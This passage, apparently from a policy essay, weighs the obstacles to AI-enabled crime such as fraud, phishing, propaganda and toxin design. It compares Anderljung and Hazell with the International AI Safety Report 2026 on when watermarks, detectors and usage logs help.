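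Some crimes are difficult because they require skill. Criminals now sell ready-made AI hacking tools that let less skilled people carry out attacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Designing a poison has also become easier. In 2021 two researchers set a drug-design program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours it had produced more than 40,000 candidate toxins on an ordinary laptop. Anyone who wanted to use one would still have to obtain the ingredients and make it.

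Labour matters more in *spear phishing*, phishing tailored to a particular person, because the attacker has to research each target and write a plausible message. In a small experiment from 2018, an automated system sent tailored phishing tweets much faster than a person could, and about as many recipients clicked.

Fraudsters also have to move the money. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so exchanges are well placed to block much of this fraud. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Anderljung and Hazell note that US law limits how much cardholders pay for unauthorised charges, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

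Propagandists need an audience, and Li and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that distributing misinformation is harder than creating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that distribution often costs more than creation. It adds that only about 1 per cent of the social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated, though this figure excludes any AI content that nobody recognised. Anderljung and Hazell think the scarce resource is authentic-looking accounts, and suggest that platforms could check users' identity documents or charge a small fee.

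None of these obstacles disproves the concealment hypothesis, because a scheme can need several things. A faked leak must reach readers and seem genuine to them, so preventing either would stop it. The obstacles also help show how much AI adds. If a gang can already contact more victims than it can launder money from, cheaper messages will bring in little extra money.

### Where provenance signals are recommended

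| Risk | Anderljung and Hazell | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fake images | Watermarks that help platforms label or remove images | Watermarks and signed records, combined with other measures |
| Fraud and phishing | Identifying AI text, limiting access and monitoring users | The same measures as for fake images |
| Influence campaigns | AI labels, checks on accounts and limits on how far content spreads | Labels have not proved effective against manipulation |
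| Computer intrusion | Using AI to find and fix flaws first | Detecting malicious use, vetting users and using AI for defence |

Anderljung and Hazell recommend watermarks mainly because watermarks make later measures work better. A platform could use one to find and remove a pornographic fake even if no viewer believed it was real, so this use doesn't rely on the concealment hypothesis. Watermarks also interfere little with honest use, which Anderljung and Hazell consider an important advantage.

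Honest users lose more when someone acts on the signal, especially if the signal is unreliable. In discussing spear phishing, Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI detector that recognised 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. In the most favourable case of the earlier email example, a perfect mark was 16 times as common on malicious email as on honest email. With OpenAI's detector, a malicious email would be only 2.3 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged.

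They would keep the most dangerous design tools on servers run by the tools' developers, who could filter the results, approve legitimate researchers and log who generated which compound. They don't suggest watermarks for toxins. The log is a kind of provenance record, but it is useful for identifying the user, since everyone involved already knows that AI designed the compound. They think checks by companies that make chemicals to order probably matter even more.

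The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more doubtful about signals that rely on people's judgement. It cites an experiment in which warnings raised the share of people who identified an AI-generated video from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent. This appears to be the five-video experiment described earlier, which tested only a general warning. A label on the fake itself would have told viewers the answer. The review's other objection applies even to a perfect label, because child sexual abuse material is harmful even when everyone knows it is synthetic.
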